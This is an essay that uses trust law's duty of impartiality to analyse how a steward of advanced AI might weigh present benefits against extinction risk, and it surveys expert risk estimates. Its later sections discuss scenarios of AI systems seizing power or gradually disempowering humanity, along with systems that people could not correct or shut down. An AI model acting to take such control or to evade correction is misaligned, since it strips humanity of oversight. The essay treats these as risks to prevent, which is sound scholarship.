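# Does a duty to balance present and future beneficiaries survive a risk of extinction from AI?

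## The trustee's duty to balance, and the risk that puts it in question

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person, the trustee, holds property (the trust fund) for the benefit of others. Many trusts provide for two generations in turn. In the example that opens CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a casebook chapter for American law students, a will leaves an estate in trust for a daughter as long as she lives, and then for the grandchildren alive at her death. The daughter is the income beneficiary, who has a right to what the fund yields during her life, such as interest, rent or dividends. The grandchildren are the remainder beneficiaries, who have a right to what is left when she dies. The trustee must serve both, though their interests often conflict.

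A government or company that controls advanced AI faces a similar choice. Moving fast could bring cures and wealth to people alive today, while moving slowly could make the world safer for those who come after them. The trustee's duty to balance the interests of both groups is an attractive model for this decision. But a trustee who balances them assumes that something will reach the later group, and human extinction would leave neither a fund nor anyone to receive it. Should the government or company still balance, giving heavy weight to the catastrophe, or does balancing no longer apply to a risk of this kind?

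### What impartiality requires

Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute whose section 803 sets out the duty of impartiality. The Maine Legislature's *§803. Impartiality*, a typical enactment, requires a trustee with two or more beneficiaries to act impartially in investing, managing and distributing the property, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests."

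Due regard does not mean equal shares. Under Pennsylvania's version, which Pocket Law's *Impartiality* reproduces, the trustee need not treat beneficiaries equally, only equitably in light of the trust's purposes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* adds that the trustee must respect any sign of an intention to favor one of them. An equal split would also be hard to define in practice, because the daughter receives income for an uncertain number of years and the grandchildren receive a lump sum at the end.

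Under section 232 of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, the trustee must provide the income beneficiary with a reasonable income and take care to preserve the property for the remainder beneficiary (the section is reprinted by CALI). The trustee has no duty to endanger the principal (the fund itself, as opposed to its yield) for the sake of a large income, but does have a duty not to sacrifice income merely to make the principal grow. This distinction between protecting the fund and growing it matters for AI because an existential catastrophe threatens the fund itself and not just some of its growth.

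A 1945 New Jersey case concerned the rule against sacrificing income. Frederick Hemsley had left about $3 million in trust, with the income to go to his widow and daughter and the principal to his grandchildren. The trustee asked the court whether to sell tax-exempt bonds at a profit of about $231,000 and buy government bonds that paid 2 percent. The profit would have enlarged the fund. But by the family's figures, the sale would have cut the widow's after-tax income by 58 percent and the daughter's by 46 percent, and the new bonds would have been no safer than the old ones. The court told the trustee it had no duty to sell.

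Virginia's highest court also sided with an income beneficiary, in *Sturgis v. Stinson*. A farm worth $1.5 million made up about three quarters of a doctor's estate, and the most it paid his widow in any year was $1,265.99, or 0.084 percent of its value. His children, the remainder beneficiaries, wanted to keep it. The majority adopted the rule that a trustee must sell property that yields far less than the going rate, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. Two justices dissented because they read the will as showing that the doctor had kept the farm in his estate for his children's benefit, and they thought his intention should control.

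### A fund of $1,000,000

Suppose a trustee holds $1,000,000 for a daughter for 20 years and then for the grandchildren. Bonds pay 5 percent a year and do not grow in value. Shares pay 2 percent and grow by 4 percent a year. The trustee pays out all the income and leaves the principal alone.

| Investment | Daughter's income in year 1 | Her income over 20 years | What remains for the grandchildren |
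|---|---|---|---|
| All bonds | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Half bonds, half shares | $35,000 | about $798,000 | about $1,596,000 |
| All shares | $20,000 | about $596,000 | about $2,191,000 |

The last figure is $1,000,000 multiplied by 1.04 twenty times. Moving from bonds to shares costs the daughter about $404,000 and gains the grandchildren about $1,191,000, so each dollar she gives up brings them just under three. A trustee who chooses shares treats a dollar for her as worth less than that many dollars for them, and a trustee who chooses bonds treats it as worth more. These figures leave out timing and inflation, which matter. With inflation at 2 percent a year, the million that remains in bonds would buy only what $673,000 buys at the start. Either trustee is balancing, which means weighing interests against each other at some finite rate of exchange.

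A trustee could defend any of the three. The all-share fund is the most open to challenge, since 2 percent is well below what bonds pay, but it is far less lopsided than the Sturgis farm. Both the daughter and the grandchildren get something in every row, so the only dispute is over how much.

The trustee could also put the fund into a venture that pays 8 percent a year but has a one-in-ten chance of wiping it out before the 20 years are up. The daughter would get $80,000 a year for as long as the fund lasted, and the grandchildren would get $1,000,000 or nothing. The trustee can still calculate the grandchildren's expected share, which is nine-tenths of $1,000,000, or $900,000. But that doesn't settle whether a trustee may reason this way about a whole fund, which courts have had to decide.

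### From the trustee to the steward of advanced AI

In this report, a steward is any person or body that controls advanced AI and owes duties like a trustee's. The steward's trust fund is the capacity of the world under human direction to support good lives. People alive today are the income beneficiaries, and future generations are the remainder beneficiaries. If the steward moves quickly, a cure may arrive some years earlier, saving patients who would have died in the interval, and incomes may rise sooner. But if the same haste leaves too little time to check whether the systems behave as their makers intend, later generations bear much of the danger.

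The analogy with a trust is imperfect. The courts in both cases looked first for what the dead man had wanted, but a steward has no will to consult, so only the default rule of due regard carries over. People alive today would also suffer in a catastrophe, whereas the daughter keeps whatever income the trustee has already paid her.

Trustees and stewards also have different incentives. CALI notes that trustees often favor the remainder beneficiaries, partly to protect themselves. If the daughter sues for more income and wins, the trustee can pay her from the fund. If the grandchildren sue because the principal has shrunk, the trustee may have to pay them with his own money. A steward answers to voters, customers or investors alive now and can't be sued by people born in 2150, so self-interest probably leads the steward to favor present people.

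The largest difference is what the steward could lose. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Permanent disempowerment is an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its own future, whether or not people survive. If a trustee ruins a fund, the grandchildren can still earn a living, but extinction would remove the remainder beneficiaries along with the fund. It is therefore unclear whom, if anyone, extinction would wrong.

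### Three answers

Suppose a steward has the options below. The figures are purely illustrative.

| Option | Chance of existential catastrophe | Lives that earlier cures save |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10% | 100 million |
| Deploy after 5 years of testing | 1% | 60 million |
| Deploy after 20 years of testing | 0.9% | 10 million |

One possible answer is *lexical priority for safety*. Lexical priority is precedence so strict that no amount of the lower good can make up for any loss of the higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. A steward who gives safety lexical priority compares the chances of catastrophe first, and considers cures only when two options carry the same risk. This steward waits 20 years, even though the last 15 years of testing reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and 50 million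 people die because of that delay. The steward would still wait if those 15 years reduced the risk by one chance in a billion.

Another answer is *balancing at a finite rate*. The steward has to decide how many lives saved by cures would justify one extra percentage point of risk. If the number is below about 4.4 million, the steward deploys now. Between 4.4 million and 500 million, the steward tests for 5 years, and above 500 million, for 20. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive and nothing else about it counted, one percentage point of risk would amount to 80 million expected deaths, and the steward would test for 5 years. A steward who also counts future generations may use a rate many times higher, and would then make the same choices in this table as the steward with lexical priority. Unlike lexical priority, though, any finite rate allows a large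 enough benefit to justify the extra risk.

The remaining answer is *balancing within a survival constraint*. A survival constraint is a condition on survival that a policy must meet before the steward compares its benefits with those of other policies. Its simplest form is a risk ceiling, a maximum probability of catastrophe. A ceiling of 1 percent rules out deploying now but allows both slower options, and the steward chooses 5 years of testing because it saves more people than 20 years. The steward who treats a percentage point of risk as equivalent to 80 million lives makes the same choice. That steward would switch to deploying now if it saved 800 million people instead of 100 million, but a steward with the ceiling would not.

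### How large the experts think the risk is

The size of the risk matters a great deal to two of these answers. If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a one-in-ten chance means 800 million expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. A steward who balances would treat these risks differently, and a risk ceiling might rule out the larger one and allow the smaller. Under lexical priority, the steward must avoid both, regardless of their size.

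The most recent large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, received 2,052 responses, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It gives a median answer of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent on the general question about the worst outcomes, compared with a median of 5 percent a year earlier.

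*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question from the 2023 round, which asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The question covers extinction and permanent disempowerment together and sets no deadline. A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely but a lasting loss of control quite likely could honestly answer 10 percent.

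The researchers disagree widely. AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for the same round, with some answers as high as 100, and takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. That seems too strong, because three quarters of these researchers put the risk at 1 percent or more, so at most a quarter can think it is anything like one in a million. They could all be wrong, and Portfolio notes that AI Impacts itself urges caution because even experts may be inaccurate about an unprecedented event.

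There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the 10 percent. Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to responded. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less in the venues it drew on. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question among the self-selected audience of a talk at Harvard, before the talk began. Individual estimates attract more attention than surveys but are less informative. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

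Forecasting exercises tend to produce lower numbers, though they cover different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow. If progress is rapid, the estimates for those years are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Humanity could recover from most such catastrophes, so extinction should be less likely than these figures. But the definition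 leaves out any loss of control in which few people die.

Some other alarming figures use a much lower threshold for catastrophe and are not estimates of existential risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. The Covid-19 pandemic passed both thresholds and did not come close to ending humanity.

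So "nonzero" means something like one in ten to the median AI researcher, and a few in a hundred on some of the more cautious forecasts. A balancing steward needs to know how much the risk would fall by waiting, and none of these estimates quite measures that. The institute's two scenarios come closest, with 2 percent and 10 percent by 2100, but they describe how capable AI has become by 2030, not what anyone has decided to do about it. The researchers who supply the estimates also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked them what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one.

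## How the law treats a risk of losing the whole fund

Since at least 1830, American judges have ruled on trustees who risked a fund's capital. They generally continued to balance the interests of present and future beneficiaries, but disagreed about which risks a trustee may take at all. The modern rule requires trustees to spread the fund so widely that a total loss is very unlikely, so courts rarely have to decide how the duty applies to a risk of losing the whole fund.

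### Capital at hazard

The strict view comes from New York. Charles King died in 1845 and left each of his children $15,000. The interest would pay for their upkeep and education, and they would receive the principal when they came of age. The executors bought railroad, canal and bank shares, along with some bonds. In *King v Talbot* (1869), Judge Woodruff of the New York Court of Appeals held that the executors had no right to buy the shares. He wrote that prudent people often gamble with their own capital, but "in the affairs of a trust they may not."

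Woodruff gave the trustee three duties, in order: to make the fund secure, to earn interest on it, and to keep it where the trustee could always recall it for the beneficiaries. Once the money was in shares, its safety depended on the company's managers. The trustee could sell the shares, but nobody could know in advance what they would fetch. Peters and Richards, in *The Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, say New York excluded bank, insurance and private shares because the trustee had to be able to recall the money.

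Woodruff's rule works like a survival constraint. It rules out shares, because a fund invested in them survives only if a business succeeds, and leaves the rest to the trustee's discretion. Woodruff allowed loans secured on land, though he conceded that they sometimes lose money even when a trustee chooses them carefully. His rule therefore does not give safety lexical priority, which would have required a trustee to find the safest loan in the state and take it, however little it paid.

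Woodruff did not have to choose between generations, because the King children had a right to both the interest and the principal. A New York judge came closer to that choice in *Goodwin v. Howe* (1881). Because an infant's rights were at stake, the judge refused to let a trustee depart from Woodruff's rule, even if following it reduced the present beneficiaries' income. This is about as close as these cases come to giving capital strict priority. New York judges kept to the policy for decades. In *In re the Construction of the Will of Robbins*, which cites a 1928 statute, the court wrote that the policy "has stood unquestioned to this day."

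The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had taken a more relaxed view in 1830, in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. A man had left $50,000 in trust to support his widow, with the remainder going to the college and the hospital after her death. The trustees held shares in manufacturing and insurance companies. When the shares fell, the college and the hospital asked the trustees to make up the loss.

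Judge Putnam refused, pointing out that government credit had sunk badly at the end of the last war, that land fluctuates in value, and that a title to land can fail even after a careful search. "Do what you will," he wrote, "the capital is at hazard." A court could require only that trustees act faithfully and use sound discretion, as prudent people do when they invest for the long term, considering both probable income and probable safety.

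It helped these trustees that the will let them buy "other stock" besides government debt and bank shares, and that the dead man had put nearly half his property into manufacturing. Putnam also said it would be unsound to buy shares in a company that paid large dividends but whose charter would run out at about the time the widow was likely to die, since nothing would then remain for those who came after her. So a trustee could not plan to use up the capital, though he could accept a risk to it.

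### The prudent investor rule

Modern American law follows Putnam and goes further. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute of 1994, sets out the current rule, and *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* reports that every state has enacted a statute applying it to trusts. The act forbids no type of investment as such. The trustee picks a level of risk that suits the purposes of the trust, and a court judges each investment as part of the whole portfolio. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints the model text with its drafters' comments, and the Utah Legislature's *Standard of care*, in effect since May 2025, keeps the same wording.

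The drafters gave up fixed categories partly because they had protected capital badly. Trustees once thought long-term bonds ideal, then discovered how much inflation could erode their value. In the act's preface, quoted by the law firm Stimmel Law, the drafters make the tradeoff between risk and return the trustee's "central consideration," which requires the trustee to balance the two.

But the drafters paired this freedom with a duty to diversify, which they explained by distinguishing compensated from uncompensated risk. A start-up has to offer investors a higher expected return than an established company does, which compensates them for the extra risk. The risk of owning too few companies is uncompensated, because investors do not get a higher expected return for taking it. For example, someone who held only international oil shares during the 1973 embargo earned nothing extra for taking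 a risk they could have reduced by also holding shares in domestic oil and coal.

The duty to diversify has exceptions. A trustee may sometimes be justified in keeping a family business, for instance, or a large holding of shares that would be heavily taxed if sold. Diversification also doesn't settle how to divide the fund's earnings between income and remainder beneficiaries. Gordon, a law professor who criticized the older rule for deterring sound investments, argued that this division is the only significant point of conflict between modern portfolio theory and trust doctrine.

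### A one-in-fifty chance of losing everything

Suppose the trustee with $1,000,000, who was choosing between bonds at 5 percent and shares, gets a third offer. A private company will pay 7 percent a year on the whole sum and return it after 20 years. The company has a one-in-fifty chance of failing before then and paying nothing more.

The daughter would receive $70,000 a year instead of the $50,000 that bonds pay. Even if any failure came on the first day, her expected income over 20 years would be 98 percent of $1,400,000, or $1,372,000, which is $372,000 more than bonds would pay her. The grandchildren's expected share would fall by $20,000, to $980,000. The daughter would gain more than $18 for each dollar the grandchildren lost on average, so a trustee who looked only at expected dollars would accept.

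A court would probably find against that trustee if the company failed, because the trustee could have earned the same expected income with less risk. If 20 such companies were looking for loans, the trustee could have lent each of them $50,000. The daughter's expected income and the grandchildren's expected share would be unchanged, but the chance of losing everything would almost disappear if the companies failed independently of one another. The chance that at least one company fails would be about one in three, and each failure would lose 5 percent of the fund. The chance of losing a fifth of the fund or more would be about 1 in 1,700. The one-in-fifty chance of ruin was therefore an uncompensated risk, meaning that it brought no extra expected return.

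The trustee might also insure the principal. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so an insurer might charge about $3,000.

| Investment | Daughter's yearly income if nothing fails | Grandchildren's expected share | Chance that they get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | close to zero |
| One company | $70,000 | $980,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Twenty companies | $70,000 | $980,000 | far below 1 in a trillion |
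| One company, insured | $67,000 | about $1,000,000 | only if the insurer fails too |

If the trustee could neither spread the risk nor insure against it, a court would look at the terms of the trust. Whoever creates a trust can widen, narrow or abolish the prudent investor rule, and a trustee who reasonably relies on those terms is not liable. The court would also consider what each beneficiary needs. The drafters contrast a trust for an elderly widow of modest means, which can bear little risk, with one that builds up wealth for a rich young heir. If $50,000 already covers the daughter's needs and the grandchildren have no other money, the case for the extra $20,000 is weak. It is stronger if she is short of money and they are well off, although she too would lose her income if the company failed.

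The judges would ask where the one-in-fifty figure came from, because trustees must make a reasonable effort to verify the facts behind an investment. In *Estate of Collins*, a California case that the drafters cite, trustees lent money against a second mortgage on undeveloped land without having the land appraised, and relied on unaudited accounts. The court held them liable for the losses. But trustees "are not insurers," as the drafters put it. Courts judge a decision by what the trustee could know at the time, so a trustee who investigates properly is not liable if the investment still loses money.

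### When a company nears insolvency

In English company law, unlike in the trust cases, the weight given to different people's interests changes as the danger grows. Directors normally run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. In *BTI 2014 LLC (Appellant) v Sequana SA and others (Respondents)* (2022), the UK Supreme Court had to decide when directors must also consider the company's creditors.

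In May 2009 the directors of AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to the company's only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent, but it faced an uncertain bill for cleaning up pollution in the Fox River in Wisconsin. Phillips, Arnold and Kok report in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* that the bill proved much larger than the directors had estimated. AWA went into insolvent administration in 2018. BTI, which had taken over AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for the amount of the dividend. All five judges rejected the claim and described how the directors' duty changes.

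| State of the company | What directors must do about creditors |
|---|---|
| Solvent, with a real risk of insolvency at some later date | Nothing beyond their ordinary duty to the company |
| Insolvent or on the verge of it, or insolvent liquidation is probable | Balance creditors' interests against shareholders', with more weight for creditors as the trouble deepens |
| Insolvent liquidation is inevitable | Treat creditors' interests as paramount |

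The Law Gazette called this a sliding scale, though the judges gave no formula. Let *w* be the weight that directors give to a loss for creditors compared with an equal loss for shareholders. Under fixed balancing, *w* is constant at every level of danger. Under lexical priority for creditors, *w* is infinite as soon as they face any danger. On the sliding scale, *w* rises as the company's position worsens but stays finite until liquidation is inevitable.

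They were wary of calling creditors' interests "paramount" before that last stage. Lord Reed and Lord Briggs approved the reasoning of a Guernsey judge who had rejected the word because running a troubled company for its creditors alone may be right in most cases but not all. Lady Arden read the duty more strictly. She thought directors must not materially harm creditors, so before attempting a rescue they must be satisfied that it would leave creditors better off than immediate liquidation would. Her test is closer to a constraint than to a balancing of interests, and Phillips and colleagues note that the other judges did not share her view.

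A scale like this is attractive for a steward of advanced AI because it would count present benefits fully while the danger is remote and give more weight to safety as the danger grows. But in company law the shift comes very late. AWA ran a real risk of insolvency and eventually failed, yet its directors had no duty to consider creditors when they paid the dividend. A steward who used the court's threshold could disregard a 10 percent chance of extinction because extinction was not yet probable. The steward could adopt a lower threshold, but the judgment gives no guidance on choosing one.

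The reason for the scale doesn't carry over either. When a company fails, shareholders lose first and creditors divide what is left. As insolvency approaches, shareholders have less at stake and creditors bear more of the risk. Creditors' interests become paramount at the end because shareholders have nothing of value left in the company, so putting creditors first doesn't override anyone who still has something to lose.

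Extinction would take everything from both people alive today and future generations. If it were certain to happen in ten years, a steward could help only people living before then, so the scale would be reversed and the income beneficiaries would come first. A sensible scale for a steward would therefore have to depend on how much a decision changes the risk, not simply on how high the risk already is.

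### Where the analogy with a trust breaks down

The trustee made a one-in-fifty chance of ruin acceptable by lending to 20 companies instead of one. A steward can't spread humanity across 20 separate worlds, and adding more AI developers would increase the risk. If 20 developers each ran an independent one-in-fifty risk of causing extinction, there would again be about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure. That failure would cause human extinction, whereas one failed loan would lose the trustee 5 percent of the fund.

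Insurance has the same problem. It works because the insurer survives the loss and can pay for it afterward, but after extinction there would be no insurer and nobody to collect.

Courts can also repair much of the damage a bad trustee does. More than 20 years after Charles King's death, the New York Court of Appeals let his children refuse the shares and claim their $15,000 legacies with interest. Woodruff saw no reason why a beneficiary couldn't keep the investments that had done well and reject the others. Putnam defended private companies partly because investors can sue them, while "the government can only be supplicated." Extinction would leave no claimant, defendant or court. Permanent disempowerment might leave survivors with a grievance, but probably no court able to enforce a judgment against whatever had taken control.

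Future beneficiaries also haven't consented to the risk. The trustees in *In re Hall* put $25,000 into an umbrella company that had no established business, and the court held them liable when the money was lost. The income beneficiaries who had agreed to the investment could not complain, but their agreement did not fully excuse the trustees. People alive today might likewise accept a risk for themselves, but they can't accept it for people who don't exist yet.

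### What a defender of the model can answer

Trust law gives little support to lexical priority, since even its strictest judges let trustees make loans that might fail. But it doesn't simply let a steward balance as usual. A trustee who could not spread the risk, insure against it or compensate anyone afterward would have to treat the private company's offer with far more caution than its expected value in dollars would justify, and a steward facing extinction can never do any of those things.

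A defender of the model can reply that this is the duty working as it should. The prudent investor rule requires trustees to fit the level of risk to the trust's circumstances, and it is hard to think of a graver circumstance than a loss that nobody could spread, insure or repair. On this view, a steward who gives due regard to both groups will conclude that very few present benefits justify a substantial risk to everything. The lack of a court makes the duty hard to enforce but doesn't remove it, since a trustee who gambles away a fund does wrong even if no beneficiary ever finds out. Putnam's remark about hazard applies to stewards too, because a steward who delays AI still faces other dangers in the meantime.

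The defender can also draw on Woodruff. If a steward must be able to recall the fund, then deploying an AI system that people could not later correct or shut down would be a breach, even if nobody knew how likely it was to cause disaster. Modern trust law no longer applies the recall requirement to shares, because its drafters thought that close attention to risk and return protects beneficiaries better than a list of forbidden investments. Their argument is much weaker for a fund that the trustee can't diversify.

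These replies seem to me largely right, but they don't tell a steward how much risk is too much. Under the Maine Legislature's text, a prudent trustee behaves as other trustees in a similar position would. That works when thousands of trustees have built up a common practice. But only a handful of companies and governments could control advanced AI, and if they are racing one another, each could cite the others' haste as evidence of its own prudence. The standard would have to come from another source, and whoever set it would need a view on how bad extinction is and whom it would wrong. The trust cases don't help with those questions, because each began with existing beneficiaries who could bring a claim.

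## Extinction and permanent disempowerment as two different losses

Extinction would leave no future beneficiaries to bring a claim, while permanent disempowerment might leave them alive and well provided for but without control of the fund. An argument for putting the prevention of one of these losses ahead of every present benefit may therefore fail for the other.

### What each catastrophe takes away

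In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes, based on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. By this he meant roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it |
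| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it, but in a very bad way that nobody can put right |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good |

Disempowerment doesn't have a class of its own. It would be a flawed realization if AI systems took control and built an advanced civilization that did little good for anyone, or a subsequent ruination if people used AI well for a century and then lost control of it.

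A loss of control that left humans comfortable might not count as an existential catastrophe. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which concerns the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and AI systems could themselves be such life. If they went on to build a flourishing civilization, even human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe under this definition. A steward can't take this view so easily because a steward, like a trustee, owes duties to particular beneficiaries and doesn't discharge them by finding someone else who would enjoy the property more.

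Losing control also means more than delegating decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people often delegate decisions but can still change the rules or take the authority back. Disempowered people might still vote and pass laws, but their votes and laws would change nothing.

Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food, shelter or company. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. An AI system might pay people for their labor, and to prevent human interference it might only keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments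 already do.

Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he calls the case for expecting this speculative. He also links disenfranchisement to extinction, because people who want humanity to continue now make many important decisions, and that safeguard would disappear if AI systems without this concern made them instead. So a steward who accepts a comfortable loss of control may also be accepting a higher risk of extinction later.

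### Losing control without a takeover

Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly described AI systems seizing power suddenly. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of newer scenarios, Kulveit and colleagues introduced "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 in contrast to these. Their account doesn't require any AI system to rebel.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to look after people. Those that hold back from using AI in this way risk falling behind competitors, and people who have lost their economic importance find it harder to defend their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude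 that this could permanently disempower humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe because of the lost potential.

Taxes show how the incentive might change. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, and an epidemic keeps a tenth of workers at home. The government loses 5 percent of its revenue, which is a strong reason to pay for hospitals. If wages supplied only 2 percent of its revenue, the same epidemic would cost it 0.2 percent.

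Retired people do little paid work, yet the law protects their savings and pensions, partly because they can vote and because the officials who run the pension system expect to retire themselves. A world run mostly by AI systems could protect everyone's property too, but these two safeguards would mean little once voting had no effect and AI systems had replaced the officials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* raises a different difficulty, which is that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. If mass unemployment caused enough unrest to stop that progress, people might recover their influence before the loss became permanent. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible incentives, but these alone don't show that people would fail to react in time.

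### Whether a comfortable loss of control is a catastrophe

The trust model makes disempowerment look fairly ordinary. The trustee controls the fund for as long as the daughter and the grandchildren benefit from it, and nobody thinks this is a catastrophe. If AI systems managed the world's resources well and paid everyone a generous income, it isn't obvious what people could complain about.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have lost their freedom. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A dog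 with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow thinks people would be in the same position. Even if the superintelligence consulted them about everything, they could never overthrow it, and only its good will would protect them.

On this account, a trust differs from domination because the trustee answers to a court. The daughter can't tell the trustee which bonds to buy, but she can sue him, and a judge can remove him. A superintelligence would be a trustee whom no judge could remove. Much the same would be true of a small group of people who used AI to put themselves beyond challenge, which Bales mentions as another way of disempowering everyone else.

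Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also count against God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who would still like God to exist must reject one of Sparrow's premises. This reply won't persuade readers who would not want God to exist. It also leaves out that a steward who built such a power would be imposing it on billions of people who had never agreed to it.

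Luck explains well what would follow if Sparrow were right. People board planes despite a small chance of a crash because the best outcome is a safe landing. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. In the same way, if even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster, a steward wouldn't need to know the probability of an unfriendly one. But a passenger who would die without treatment at the destination might board anyway. Sparrow shows that domination is a real loss, but not that it outweighs every cure or rise in income.

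How bad people think permanent disempowerment is will depend on how much they value running their own affairs. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) calls the loss of autonomy an existential risk and compares it to slavery, which people once defended by saying that a happy slave had no need of freedom. A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the opposite view, that disempowerment is fine if a better and smarter system replaces human control. The comparison with slavery seems too strong for a world in which nobody forces people to work or sells their children. But the reader's view depends on the new system being better, and the people living under it could not correct it if it turned out to be worse.

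### Who has a complaint if nobody is born?

Suppose the daughter in the trust dies childless. The gift to her children fails, and the property goes to whomever the will names next, or back to the dead person's estate. The law doesn't treat this as a wrong to the children she never had. A court can appoint someone to represent children she might have later, but that person protects what they will receive if they are born. The trustee has no duty to encourage her to have them. Even if the trustee murdered her to keep her from having heirs, prosecutors would charge him with killing her, not with any offense against the children she might have had.

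The law can tolerate a class of beneficiaries with no members partly because the property then goes to someone else. After human extinction, nobody would be there to receive it, unless AI systems did.

A related puzzle arises when later people do exist. Suppose the trustee carelessly loses half of the $1,000,000 fund. The daughter has to take a job in another city, where she meets the father of her child, Ana. Ana eventually inherits $500,000. If the trustee had been careful, Ana's mother would have stayed at home and Ana would never have existed. Ana's life is well worth living, so the trustee's carelessness hasn't made her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and it is unclear how he has wronged her. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*, and Derek Parfit made it famous.

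It would be strange for a court to accept this as a defense. The trustee owed a duty to whoever turned out to belong to the class, and Ana belongs to it. An account of the steward's duty needs a similar answer, because decisions about advanced AI would change whom people around the world met and when they had children. Within a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the steward had chosen differently. If the steward owes a duty to future generations as a class, people born into a disempowered world can say that the steward breached it.

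Extinction is a harder case than disempowerment because it leaves no future beneficiaries. A duty to whoever the beneficiaries turn out to be doesn't obviously require ensuring that there are any. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the absence of later generations is not in itself a loss. On an *impersonal view*, the loss of good future lives counts even if it deprives nobody in particular. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree much less about why.

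### The contractualist answer

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no individual could reasonably reject. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this test in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2020). She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them. She accepts only the last two, because only those give a particular person grounds for complaint.

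These grounds are ample for objecting to a violent extinction. But suppose that everyone alive freely and cheerfully decided to have no children, and that machines cared for the last of them in old age. No one would suffer or die early, so a contractualist would have little to object to, which many people find hard to believe. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question the argument's assumption that failing to exist can't harm a merely possible person. If possible people could have complaints, extinction would give rise to an enormous number of complaints. But it is hard to say who those people are, and the law on childless daughters recognizes no such complaints.

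### The value of humanity's continuing

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a different reason to prevent extinction. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. This doesn't require creating as many happy people as possible, just as someone who thinks a species of whale should survive need not want as many whales as possible.

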